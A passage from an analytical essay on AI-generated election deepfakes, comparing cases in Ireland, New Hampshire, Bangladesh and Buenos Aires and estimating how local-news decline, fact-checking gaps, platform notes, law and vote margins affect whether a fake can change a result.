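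On the night before the vote, a fake video showed Macri announcing that PRO was withdrawing Lospennato and supporting Adorni. El Cronista reported that a second fake video, of Lospennato, appeared a few hours later. The Buenos Aires Times' *Milei, Macri exchange insults as fake AI video angers PRO* (2025) described the Macri video as low-quality and apparently made by Milei's supporters. La Nación's *Libertarian accounts spread fake news and a fake video of Mauricio Macri* (2025) said that accounts linked to the presidential palace had spread the material.

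Because Macri led the party, faking him made it possible to tell supporters both that Lospennato was no longer running and which rival to support. A fake withdrawal announcement from Lospennato alone might have left them voting for the PRO list anyway.

The OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake of Macri Sparks Legal Action During Electoral Silence* (2025) notes that the videos appeared during the silence period. Despite the ban, Macri denied the video on X. The Tribunal Electoral de la Ciudad de Buenos Aires (2025), the city's electoral court, cited his denial when it concluded that the video was probably an AI fake and ordered X to delete the posts. PRO filed a complaint under the electoral code's article on influencing votes by deception. Macri also held a press conference on election day and, according to the Buenos Aires Herald's *Mauricio Macri denounces deepfake AI videos spread by pro-Milei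 trolls*, called the video "an attempt at electoral fraud".

Adorni's list won with 30.1 percent, ahead of Leandro Santoro's center-left list with 27.4 percent and Lospennato's with 15.9 percent. Most polls had already put Lospennato third. For the fake to explain the whole gap between the two conservative lists, almost a third of Lospennato's would-be voters would have had to switch to Adorni. About 15 percent of them switching would have been enough to account for Adorni's much smaller lead over Santoro. Even that would be a large effect for a crude video that Macri denied within hours, and nobody has shown that it happened. The seats were divided in proportion to votes, so the benefit of finishing first was mostly prestige.

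Similar fakes appeared before Argentina's national legislative elections that October. The fact-checking organization Chequeado (2025) found a fake video in which Jorge Taiana, a leading opposition candidate, seemed to withdraw. His teeth visibly changed from frame to frame. Chequeado concluded that the main fake videos were about changes of candidate or endorsement and appeared only hours before voting.

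### Comparing the four cases

The times in the table run from a fake's appearance to the opening of the polls and are approximate.

| | Ireland | New Hampshire | Bangladesh | Buenos Aires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | President | Democratic presidential nominee | Two seats in parliament | City legislators |
| Stakes | Largely ceremonial office | Mostly symbolic primary | Individual seats in an election the opposition boycotted | Half the legislature, and a test of strength between Milei and Macri |
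| Hours before voting | 58 | Under 48 | None (election day) | 10 |
| Reach | Almost 30,000 Facebook views; 160,000 for the series | 5,000–25,000 calls | Unknown | No reliable count |
| Speed of denial | Next day | Next day | Unknown | Within hours |
| Result | Connolly won with 63% | Biden won with about 64% | Nigar won, Begum lost | Lospennato came third with 15.9% |

Reporters followed the contests in Ireland and New Hampshire closely despite the low stakes, and national politicians had turned the Buenos Aires election into a national story. In all three, a credible denial appeared before the polls opened or soon afterward.

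The time left before voting mattered more than the speed of the denial. Connolly's supporters could believe the fake overnight and still learn the truth on Wednesday or Thursday, before they could vote. In Buenos Aires, a denial the next day would have reached some people only after they had voted. In Bangladesh, people were already voting, so even a quick denial would have come too late for some of them.

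Each of these fakes drew on real uncertainty about the contest, which seems to have made them believable, rather than low salience. Gavin had just quit the race in Ireland, Biden was not on the New Hampshire ballot, and candidates had been withdrawing in Bangladesh. In Buenos Aires, PRO and Milei's party had cooperated in Congress and discussed alliances. Voters can face such uncertainty in famous elections as well as obscure ones.

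A false withdrawal could still be more believable when the candidate is obscure, because it is harder to check. If Connolly had really quit, every Irish news site would have reported it at once, so Scannell could treat the lack of coverage as evidence that the video was fake. A voter couldn't infer much from a lack of coverage of a council candidate, whose real withdrawal might not be reported at all.

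Only the Bangladeshi cases come close to testing whether low salience also delays a denial. There is no record of when Nigar and Begum responded or who heard them, so we cannot tell whether the correction was slow or whether nobody outside the two constituencies recorded it.

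## Who corrects a fake in a small race

Catherine Connolly's denial of the false withdrawal video was national news in Ireland the day after the video appeared. A council candidate's denial might get no coverage. Before a correction can help, someone has to notice the fake, establish that it is false, publish a denial and get it to the people who saw the fake. Each step adds to the correction lag, and if any step fails, the correction doesn't reach those people.

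| Stage | National leader | Council candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the fake | Staff, journalists and supporters watch public posts all day | A friend or neighbor happens to see it |
| Establishing that it is false | Experts offer help and have many hours of genuine recordings to compare | There may be only the candidate's word and a few recordings of meetings |
| Publishing a denial | News outlets report it within hours | The candidate posts it online and calls the local paper, if there is one |
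| Reaching the people exposed | Broadcasters repeat it, and the party has contacts at the platforms | Volunteers knock on doors, and the candidate fills in a platform's complaint form |

Noticing a fake can depend on luck, even in a national campaign. In Slovakia, the journalist Monika Tódová learned about the forged recording because a Facebook user sent her a link. Fewer people would send a journalist a fake about a council candidate, and one shared in a private chat among an opponent's supporters might never reach anyone willing to report it.

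A candidate who cannot afford an expert might ask a chatbot whether a recording is genuine, but the answer would be unreliable. The Brennan Center, a policy institute, tested chatbots between February and August 2026 and found that most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had created the material themselves (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*).

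### Fewer local reporters

A local newspaper can help at every stage of correcting a fake, but many American communities no longer have one. *Inside the 2026 State of Local News Report*, from Northwestern University's Local News Initiative, found 238 US counties without any professional local news source in 2026, about 8 percent of all counties and 26 more than a year earlier. The report also identified 287 local news startups between 2022 and 2026, so some places are gaining coverage.

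The Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026) reports that 170 newspapers closed between July 2025 and August 2026. About 5,400 remain, down from nearly 9,000 in 2004, and only about 900 publish three or more times a week. If a fake appears the weekend before a Tuesday election, a weekly that prints on Thursdays can post a denial online but cannot print one until after the vote.

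Surviving newspapers may have few reporters to spare. The Southern Illinoisan has three news reporters for an area the size of Massachusetts and New Jersey combined. Small outlets can also spread falsehoods. Ahmed cites an Iranian operation that OpenAI reported in October 2026. It tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world, and some of the outlets published the material.

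Local coverage also affects what voters know before a fake appears. In 2010 the economists James Snyder and David Strömberg compared places where a newspaper's circulation area matched a congressional district with places where it did not. Newspapers wrote less about a representative when few of their readers lived in the district, and people there knew less about their representative. How closely a newspaper's market matches a district is rarely related to voters' interest in politics, so this is fairly good evidence that coverage increases knowledge.

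Danny Hayes and Jennifer Lawless reached a similar conclusion in 2015 after studying coverage of US House campaigns across the country. Where coverage was thinner, people were less able to evaluate the candidates and less likely to vote. Both studies concern Congress, however, and council candidates get much less coverage to begin with.

Losing a newspaper may also make voters rely more on party labels. Joshua Darr, Matthew Hitt and Johanna Dunaway found in 2018 that slightly fewer people split their votes between parties after a local newspaper closed. That could reduce the effect of a fake in a partisan race, but it would not in a primary or a non-partisan race.

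### Whom fact-checkers check

Professional fact-checkers rarely examine local politics. *Vast gaps in fact-checking across the U.S. allow politicians to elude scrutiny* (Stencel, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the work of 50 state and local fact-checking projects from January 2022 to the November election. Half the states had no such project. The table shows how many officeholders had at least one claim checked.

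| Office | Officeholders | Number checked | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor | 50 | 19 | 38% |
| US Senate | 100 | 16 | 16% |
| US House | 435 | 33 | 8% |
| State legislature | 7,386 | 47 | 0.6% |
| Mayor of a city of at least 30,000 people | More than 1,400 | 7 | 0.5% |

Members of Congress were about 14 times as likely as state legislators to have a claim checked, which gives a rough idea of how large the reporting bias in lists of deepfakes could be. But the figures cover claims made by politicians, not fakes about them, and members of Congress probably make more claims that fact-checkers consider worth checking. The figures also exclude national fact-checkers, whose work would widen the gap.

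Fact-checkers have lost capacity. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counts 61 fact-checking projects in the United States at the end of 2025, down from 65 a year earlier. The Washington Post dropped its Fact Checker column, although several local newsrooms started publishing short fact-checks. In a worldwide survey for the *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) from the IFCN, an international network of fact-checking organizations, 76 percent of organizations described their finances as vulnerable or in crisis.

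Fact-checking capacity is limited in Britain too. Full Fact told Parliament that it had produced about 217 verdicts during the 2024 general election campaign. About 4,500 candidates stood, so even if each verdict had concerned a different candidate, more than 95 percent of candidates would have had none.

### User notes on X and Meta's platforms

In the United States, Meta has replaced professional fact-checking on Facebook, Instagram and Threads with user-written notes, a system X already had. A note appears only if enough contributors find it helpful, including people who usually disagree with each other. This could benefit small races, because a resident can write a note about a council candidate whom no professional would have checked, although the note would still need enough people to rate it.

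Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, explains why this is a problem on X. In simplified form, X's main scoring system gives a note the score

score = average adjusted rating × k ÷ (k + 9)

where k is the number of ratings. Each rating is 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful or 0 for not helpful, and the system adjusts it for how generous the rater usually is and how closely their views match the note's. The score must reach 0.40. With 100 ratings, an adjusted average of 0.44 is enough. With 10 ratings it has to be 0.76, and with five it has to be 1.12, which is practically impossible.

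Laprevotte estimates that about a third of the notes that failed only this test would have passed with more ratings of the same quality. In late 2025 X added a second scoring model that can publish notes with fewer ratings, which should help somewhat. But few people who see a post about one town will be contributors, and contributors elsewhere have little basis for judging what a council candidate really said.

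Laprevotte cites research in which notes reduced resharing of misleading posts by 45 to 62 percent. But X publishes only 9 percent of its notes, on average 26 hours after the original post. A note that took 26 hours would have appeared before voting in Ireland, but too late in Buenos Aires, where the fake appeared about 10 hours before the polls opened.

*Beyond the Crowd* (2025) measures how long notes take to appear on health-related posts on X. The median wait for a first note was 10.4 hours, and ratings took another 7.2 hours to produce a verdict. Almost 88 percent of notes never received enough ratings for a verdict. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) cites a study of 90,000 posts for which users had requested a note, in which posts by frequently fact-checked authors were more likely to get one. A new account that attacks a single local candidate has no history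 of fact-checks.

Meta's *Community Notes* does not let contributors add notes to ads, private posts or messages, and a note does not reduce a post's reach. Each note must link to a supporting source. There may be none if no journalist has covered the fake, though the candidate's own statement might be enough. Meta notifies some of the people who shared or commented on a post that later receives a note, so the correction can reach them directly. It still removes content likely to interfere directly with political processes. That rule might cover a false polling date but not necessarily a smear.

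Indicator's *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact checking* tested how well notes cover claims that professionals consider important. Of the posts that the news agency AFP's US bureau had fact-checked since April 2025, only 3.0 percent on Instagram carried a note, compared with 20.5 percent on X. Meta replied that it labels twice as many posts a day with notes as it did under the fact-checking program. Both statements can be true if users and professionals check different things. The end of professional checking probably changed little for small races, because fact-checkers had covered so few of them.

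### The British detection pilot

Britain's Electoral Commission tried to detect fakes by searching for them centrally, in a pilot that ran from April to June 2026 and covered the May elections in England, Scotland and Wales. A human analyst reviewed anything the software flagged. The Commission could ask platforms to remove material but could not remove it itself.

The commission's chief executive, Vijay Rangarajan, described the results in October (Ball, 2026, *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours*). AI software analyzed about 3 million posts and flagged 147 pieces of content. Reviewers considered ten "really quite misleading", and the commission referred these to social media companies or the police. Rangarajan said they had not had a "giant effect".

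Ten in 3 million is one post in 300,000, which suggests that seriously misleading fakes were rare in the posts the commission searched. That count excludes any fakes the software missed, and Rangarajan did not say how many of the ten concerned council candidates.

The commission now aims to warn candidates within three hours of a fake appearing. A council candidate would gain more from this than a party leader, whose staff would probably have seen the fake already. The council candidate would still have to respond to the fake. Rangarajan himself doubted that the commission was the right body to monitor social media on a large scale.

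### Asking the candidate

Some voters in a small community know the candidate personally and can ask whether a recording is genuine, or may recognize that the voice is wrong. Others can ask a friend who knows the candidate. No national leader can answer voters this way, but in the smallest races such personal contact may make up for much of the missing press coverage.

How far this helps depends on the size of the electorate. Suppose a candidate knows 500 people in a town of 5,000, and each voter has ten local friends chosen at random. The chance that at least one of those friends knows the candidate is

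1 − (1 − 500/5,000)^10 = 65 percent

In a district of 260,000 people, about the size of a Los Angeles city council district, the same calculation gives 1.9 percent. People don't choose their friends at random, so the true figures would differ, but the gap would remain large.

Many races that get little attention have large electorates. A member of New Hampshire's House of Representatives represents about 3,500 people, while a California state senator represents about a million, more than a member of Congress does. Voters in the California race may have neither news coverage nor personal contact with the candidates to help them recognize a fake.

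People also have to doubt a recording before they ask about it, and a denial from someone they know does not always convince them. In January 2024, a recording spread that seemed to capture the principal of Pikesville High School in Maryland making racist and antisemitic remarks. The principal's union said it was fake, but many people believed it, and the school district put the principal on leave. In late April, after consulting forensic experts, police announced that the recording was an AI fake and charged the school's athletic director. This was not an election, but the investigation took more than three months even though the principal was well known locally.

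### Legal remedies in the United States

By June 2026, more than 30 US states had laws on AI in political advertising, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). Most require a label. Some, including Texas and Maryland, ban realistic fakes intended to deceive voters, and others let people sue over unauthorized use of their face or voice. In most states a candidate can sue the sponsor to get the ad taken down, but in Maryland only the state can enforce the law.

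Many of the laws apply only for a set period before an election, typically 60 to 120 days, according to WashU Law's *Regulating AI in Political Media*. The Texas ban covers only the last 30 days, so the fakes of James Talarico that Republicans released between March and September 2026 all first appeared too early for it. Such limits matter less for a last-minute fake, which a small campaign would find hardest to answer.

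California's laws have fared badly in court. One, AB 2839, banned knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-generated election content. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign ad, challenged it, and in October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of the law. The judge accepted that deepfakes could be dangerous but found that the law restricted too much protected speech, including satire. Parodists could avoid liability by adding a label, but at the required size, it would have filled Kohls's screen. Courts later overturned AB 2839 and a similar law in Hawaii.

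The judge also considered counterspeech, a public answer to the falsehood, a less restrictive remedy than a ban. Relying on it is reasonable for a presidential candidate, whose answer everyone can hear. It is less so for a council candidate in a county without a newspaper, although the law would have silenced satire there too.

The other law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove or label certain deceptive election content. A federal court struck it down in August 2025 because Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act protects platforms from liability for what users post. Local candidates arguably lost more from this ruling, because a duty on platforms, like the one in India, would have helped even when nobody knew who had made a fake.

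An Oregon inquiry shows how slowly enforcement can move. *Over-the-top AI campaign ads will test Oregon disclosure law* (VanderHart, 2026) describes unlabeled AI videos by Jonathan Lockwood, a candidate in the May 2026 Republican primary for a seat in Congress. One showed the district's Democratic representative, Janelle Bynum, and Governor Tina Kotek menacing children in a satanic ritual. A Democratic candidate from another district complained on May 15, four days before the primary. Lockwood lost, and the investigation was still open on July 9.

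Lockwood may not have broken the law, which exempts satire and covers only depictions that a reasonable person would believe. One of the videos showed the governor with glowing red eyes. Even if the state wins in court, it can only collect a fine of up to $10,000, which would not change votes already cast. Oregon's other investigation that year concerned a county commission candidate who may have used AI images of herself. The law therefore applies to local races, but neither case involved a local candidate trying to stop a convincing fake.

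Such a candidate would have to hire a lawyer, identify whoever was responsible and persuade a judge to act before the vote. A judge can issue a temporary order within days, but American courts are reluctant to block political speech before a full hearing. The candidate has a realistic chance if a named opponent runs a clearly deceptive ad several weeks before the election. If an anonymous account posts a fake on the last weekend, identifying its owner would probably take until after the vote. The laws might still deter local rivals who expect to be identified, although comparisons of AI use in states with and without such laws have given mixed results.

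### Legal remedies in Britain

British candidates have few legal options either. In October 2025 a fake video showed the Conservative member of parliament George Freeman defecting to Reform UK. Freeman reported it to the police, who found that the video did not meet the legal test for a crime, according to *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians* (Mortimer, 2026). A candidate can sue for defamation, but that is expensive and difficult when the account that posted the fake is anonymous.

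Full Fact's *Political deepfakes* cites a 1983 law that makes it a crime to publish false statements about a candidate's character or conduct in order to affect an election. The law does not explicitly mention synthetic audio or video. In late 2026, peers called for a ban on deepfakes of politicians, but ministers rejected it, saying there was no "reliable" way to tell what was AI-generated.

### When the denial is false

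The difficulty of proving what is genuine also helps politicians with something to hide. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested this with five survey experiments on more than 15,000 American adults. Participants either read about or watched videos of real scandals involving politicians. Some then read a made-up response in which the politician falsely dismissed the story as misinformation.

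The false denials raised support for politicians among both supporters and opponents when the scandal appeared in text, and worked better than apologizing or staying silent. They were largely ineffective against video, which suggests that people still trusted what they could see. But the researchers ran the experiments between 2020 and 2022, before realistic AI video was widely available, so a false denial of a genuine video might work better now.

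The experiments did not compare places with and without local reporters. In a national race, journalists can look for other recordings and interview witnesses, and a politician they catch lying faces a second scandal. A council candidate recorded on a single phone in a town without a newspaper runs less risk of being caught in a false denial. But if the candidate spoke at a public meeting, dozens of neighbors may have heard the remarks, and denying them could be harder than it would be for a national politician who spoke in private.

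Weak local reporting can hurt honest candidates for the same reason. Suppose voters think a recording is equally likely to be genuine or fake, and that a candidate always denies a fake. After a denial, the chance that the recording is fake is

1 ÷ (1 + share of guilty candidates who also deny)

If the risk of exposure is high and only 10 percent of guilty candidates deny a genuine recording, a denial raises the chance that the recording is fake from 50 to 91 percent. If hardly anyone checks and 80 percent of guilty candidates deny a genuine recording, the chance rises only to 56 percent. Voters then have little reason to believe an honest candidate's denial, even if it reaches all of them in time.

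## How many votes a fake would have to change

Even a fake that nobody corrects changes the result only if it changes enough votes to overcome the winner's margin. A margin of a few dozen votes in a small race may be as large a share of the electorate as a margin of tens of thousands in a statewide race, so small races may not be as easy to flip as people often expect.

### The votes needed

Suppose that in a two-candidate race, the leader would win by m votes if there were no fake. Since a switch to the rival narrows the gap by two votes and an abstention narrows it by one, the result flips if

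more than m/2 supporters switch, or more than m supporters stay home

The number of votes a fake moves is

votes moved = voters × share reached × share who believe it × share of believers who change

"Voters" means people who have not yet cast a ballot when the fake appears. The last share counts believers who abandon the leader, minus any who switch to the leader.

The table applies this to two races with a 1 percent lead.

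| | Small race | Large race |
|---|---|---|
| Votes cast | 4,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Lead | 40 | 40,000 |
| Switches needed | 21 (0.525% of voters) | 20,001 (0.500%) |
| Abstentions needed | 41 (1.025%) | 40,001 (1.000%) |

A small electorate does not by itself make a race fragile. The Green Papers' *2026 Close Contests Summary* lists unofficial results for two races of very different sizes with almost identical percentage margins. The Republican candidate for chief financial officer of Florida won by 1.9 percent, or 152,162 votes, and the Republican in Texas's second congressional district won by 2.0 percent, or 5,581 votes. Flipping the result would have taken 76,082 switched votes in Florida and 2,791 in Texas, just under 1 percent of the votes cast in each case.

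The next table shows estimates of how many votes a fake would change in the two invented races. The low and high assumptions are illustrative, not measured.

| Assumptions | Reached | Believe it | Believers who switch | Votes moved, small race | Votes moved, large race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 20% | 1% | 0.4 | 400 |
| High | 40% | 50% | 5% | 40 | 40,000 |

The fake flips both races under the high assumptions and neither under the low ones. If the same 40 or 40,000 voters stayed home instead of switching, both races would be tied.

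Among people who see the fake, 0.2 percent switch their votes under the low assumptions and 2.5 percent under the high ones. The low rate is close to the average effect of campaign contact that Kalla and Broockman found in general elections, and the high rate is close to the average they found in ballot measures. Whether voters have a party label to rely on may therefore matter more than the number of voters.

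A fake must reach more people to change the result of a larger race. Under the high assumptions, one in 40 voters who see the fake switches, so it must reach 840 voters in the small race and 800,040 in the large one. The Irish withdrawal video's roughly 30,000 Facebook views would be more than seven times the small electorate but less than 1 percent of the large one. Under the low assumptions, even reaching every voter would move only 8 votes in the small race and 8,000 in the large one, too few to change either result.

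A small race is easier to flip if someone can reach a larger share of its voters or persuade more of those they reach.

### How often elections are close

In 2003 the economists Casey Mulligan and Charles Hunter published a study of more than 56,000 US congressional and state legislative elections, some dating back to 1898. The median winning margin was 22 percent in the congressional races and 25 percent in the state ones, but the state races, which were smaller, were more often close in number of votes. Of about 40,000 state legislative elections, seven had a one-vote margin and two ended in a tie. Only one of more than 16,000 congressional elections, in Buffalo in 1910, had a one-vote margin.

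More recent figures from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics, also show little difference in percentage terms between congressional and state legislative races. *Congressional elections decided by 10 percentage points or fewer, 2014-present* gives an average of 75 such races per election between 2014 and 2022, or about 16 percent of the seats. *What to know about the margins of victory in 2024* gives the share in state legislatures as 14 percent in both 2022 and 2024.

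Much closer results are rare. The table adds 2018 figures from Ballotpedia's *In 2018, 88 state legislative races*.

| Year | State legislative seats | Margin of about 0.5 points or less | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 6,073 | 88 | 1.4% |
| 2022 | 6,278 | 65 | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 5,807 | 47 | 0.8% |

If margins between 0.5 and 1 point are about as common as those below 0.5, then 1.6 to 2.9 percent of these seats had a margin under 1 point. A fake that could overcome no more than a 1-point lead therefore could not have changed the winner in about 97 or 98 of every 100 seats.

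Figures for local elections are less complete. Ballotpedia's *How did school board incumbents fare in 2024* (2025) examined 337 contested races with an incumbent running, and roughly half had margins of 10 points or less. School boards therefore look much more competitive than legislatures, but about 30 percent of the incumbents ran for one of several seats, in races where votes are split among more candidates and margins tend to be smaller.

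Ballotpedia has found 660 elections since 2018 with margins of 10 votes or fewer (*Races decided by 10 votes or fewer*, 2025). It counted 34 in the year to September 2025 (*Last year, there were 34 elections decided by 10 votes or fewer*). Non-partisan or minor-party candidates won 18 of the 34, so some of the closest races also lack the party labels that help protect voters from being swayed by a fake. The largest of the 34 was for a Colorado House seat, decided by three votes out of 41,279.

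The November 2026 elections produced several more very close races. Political Wire's *Recounts Find Four Who Won by a Single Vote* (2026) cites a Boston Globe report on four candidates who won New Hampshire House seats by one vote. In Minnesota, officials tossed a coin to fill a Pine Island council seat after both candidates received 711 votes, according to MPR News' *Tiebreaking coin flip gives Pine Island City Council seat to Delana Weis* (2026). A fake that persuaded one person could have decided these races, but so could a counting error or a flat tire that kept one person from voting. Wisniewski's *After a recount, NH House seat decided by a single vote* (2026) reports that a recount in another New Hampshire race turned a Democrat's three-vote loss into a one-vote win. A recount can fix errors like that, but it cannot restore votes that people changed because of a fake.

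Larger races can also be decided by a few hundred votes. *How Do Election Recounts Work* (Greene, 2026) describes leads of roughly 300 votes in two US House districts, where about 150 voters switching sides would have been enough to erase the lead. In the most famous case, George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of almost 6 million. If 269 of Bush's voters there had chosen Al Gore instead, Gore would have become president.

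### How electoral rules change the arithmetic

A fake can hardly change the result of an election with only one candidate. Ballotpedia's *Analysis of uncontested elections, 2025* (2025) calls an election uncontested if it has no more candidates on the ballot than seats to fill. Of the 38,477 elections it covered through November 2025, 26,306 (68 percent) were uncontested. About half of these 38,477 elections were in Illinois and Wisconsin, which had unusually high rates. Without those two states, the figure is 55 percent.

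The most obscure offices were often the least contested. In the November 4, 2025 elections, 87 percent of water board races were uncontested, compared with 61 percent for school boards, 53 percent for city councils and 16 percent for state representatives. If half of the contested school board races are within 10 points, only about 20 percent of all school board races are that close, not far above the figures for Congress and state legislatures. A fake could still affect an uncontested seat by discouraging a challenger from running.

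Under plurality rules, the candidate with the most votes wins, even without a majority. A voter who switches from the leader to a minor candidate narrows the leader's margin over the runner-up by one vote, half as much as a switch to the runner-up would. In Colorado's third congressional district in 2026, two minor candidates together received 10,895 votes, more than the winner's lead of 6,308.

Some elections require a runoff if nobody wins a majority, so a candidate can advance by finishing second. In the first round of Romania's 2024 presidential election, Elena Lasconi took second place by about 2,700 votes out of more than 9 million. The constitutional court later annulled the round.

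Almost every state gives all its electoral votes to the presidential candidate who wins the most votes there, so a narrow lead in a decisive state matters more than a narrow national lead. Pew Research Center (2020) found that an average of 3.74 states per presidential election since 1824 had margins under 2 points. In three of the seven elections from 2000 to 2024 (43 percent), the state that gave the winner an electoral majority had a margin under 1 point, compared with about 2 percent of state legislative seats.

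Proportional systems usually soften the effect of a few votes. A party that loses 1 percent of the total vote in a 100-seat parliament loses about one seat, whether it finishes first or fourth. The exception is a party close to the threshold for winning any seats. A supporter who stays home hurts such a party almost as much as one who switches, because it needs a share of the total vote rather than a lead over a particular rival.

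In Slovakia's 2023 election, the Slovak National Party cleared the electoral threshold by about 19,000 votes and won 10 of the governing coalition's 79 seats. If it had fallen short, those 10 seats would have been split among other parties. Its two coalition partners, which won 69 seats between them, would probably have gained about five more, leaving them short of the 76 needed for a majority.

A narrowly divided legislature can give one district's voters similar influence. After the 2024 election, Democrats and Republicans each held 67 seats in Minnesota's House of Representatives. A Democrat had won one of those seats by 14 votes, so Republicans would have had a majority if eight of that candidate's voters had switched to the Republican. *The Power of One Vote*, from the Center for American Progress, describes how party control of Virginia's House of Delegates once depended on a race that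 ended in a tie.

The same number of votes matters much less when one party has a large majority. In Minnesota's first congressional district, the Democrat led by 324 votes when a recount began on November 30, 2026. Democrats had already won at least 259 of the 435 US House seats (Skinner, 2026, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*), so the recount could not affect which party controlled the House.

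Parties often know in advance which districts could decide a majority. Before the 2026 vote, MPR News' *Minnesota Capitol control up for grabs* (2026) reported that millions of dollars had gone into a few legislative races. Such races may also attract more fakes because they could decide which party holds the majority.

### One large race and many small ones

A fake can change a result only if it targets the candidate who would otherwise win and moves more votes than that candidate can spare. With reach, belief and effect combined into the size of the fake's effect, the formula for the five steps becomes

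P(result changes) = P(attempt) × P(target would have won) × P(lead is smaller than the fake's effect)

Suppose that someone is certain to release a fake in a US presidential election, that it is equally likely to target either candidate, and that it shifts the margin in the deciding state by 0.05 points. If the 43 percent of elections with a deciding margin under 1 point are spread evenly over that range, about 2.1 percent of all elections have a margin under 0.05 points. The chance that the fake changes the result is then 1 × 0.5 × 0.021, or about 1 percent.

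Suppose that a contested local race has a 1 percent chance of an attempt, that the fake shifts the margin by a full point, and that 2 percent of races are that close. The chance that a fake changes the winner is then 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.02, or 1 in 10,000. On these assumptions, a fake is about 100 times as likely to change the winner of the presidency as of any particular local race, even though the local fake shifts the margin 20 times as far.

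But there are many local races. The chance that a fake changes at least one result among N independent races, each with a chance p, is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Ballotpedia counted 12,171 contested elections in 2025. If p is 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one changed result is about 70 percent. If attempts are ten times rarer, it drops to 11 percent. The estimate is very sensitive to the rate of attempts, which is also what lists of incidents measure worst. The races may not be independent. If one group targeted many of them with the same method, successes would tend to cluster, and the chance of at least one would be lower for the same expected number of changed results.

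Under these assumptions, about 122 local fakes would change only 1.2 results on average. To change more results with the same number of fakes, an attacker would have to know which races were going to be close, and pollsters rarely survey council races.

Weighting the results by how much money each office controls makes the presidency look far more vulnerable. The federal government spends about $7 trillion a year, so a 1 percent chance of changing who leads it corresponds to roughly $70 billion. If each local office controls $20 million, 1.2 changed results correspond to $24 million. A president does not control all federal spending, but even if the president controlled only a tenth of it, the presidency would be about 300 times more exposed by this measure.
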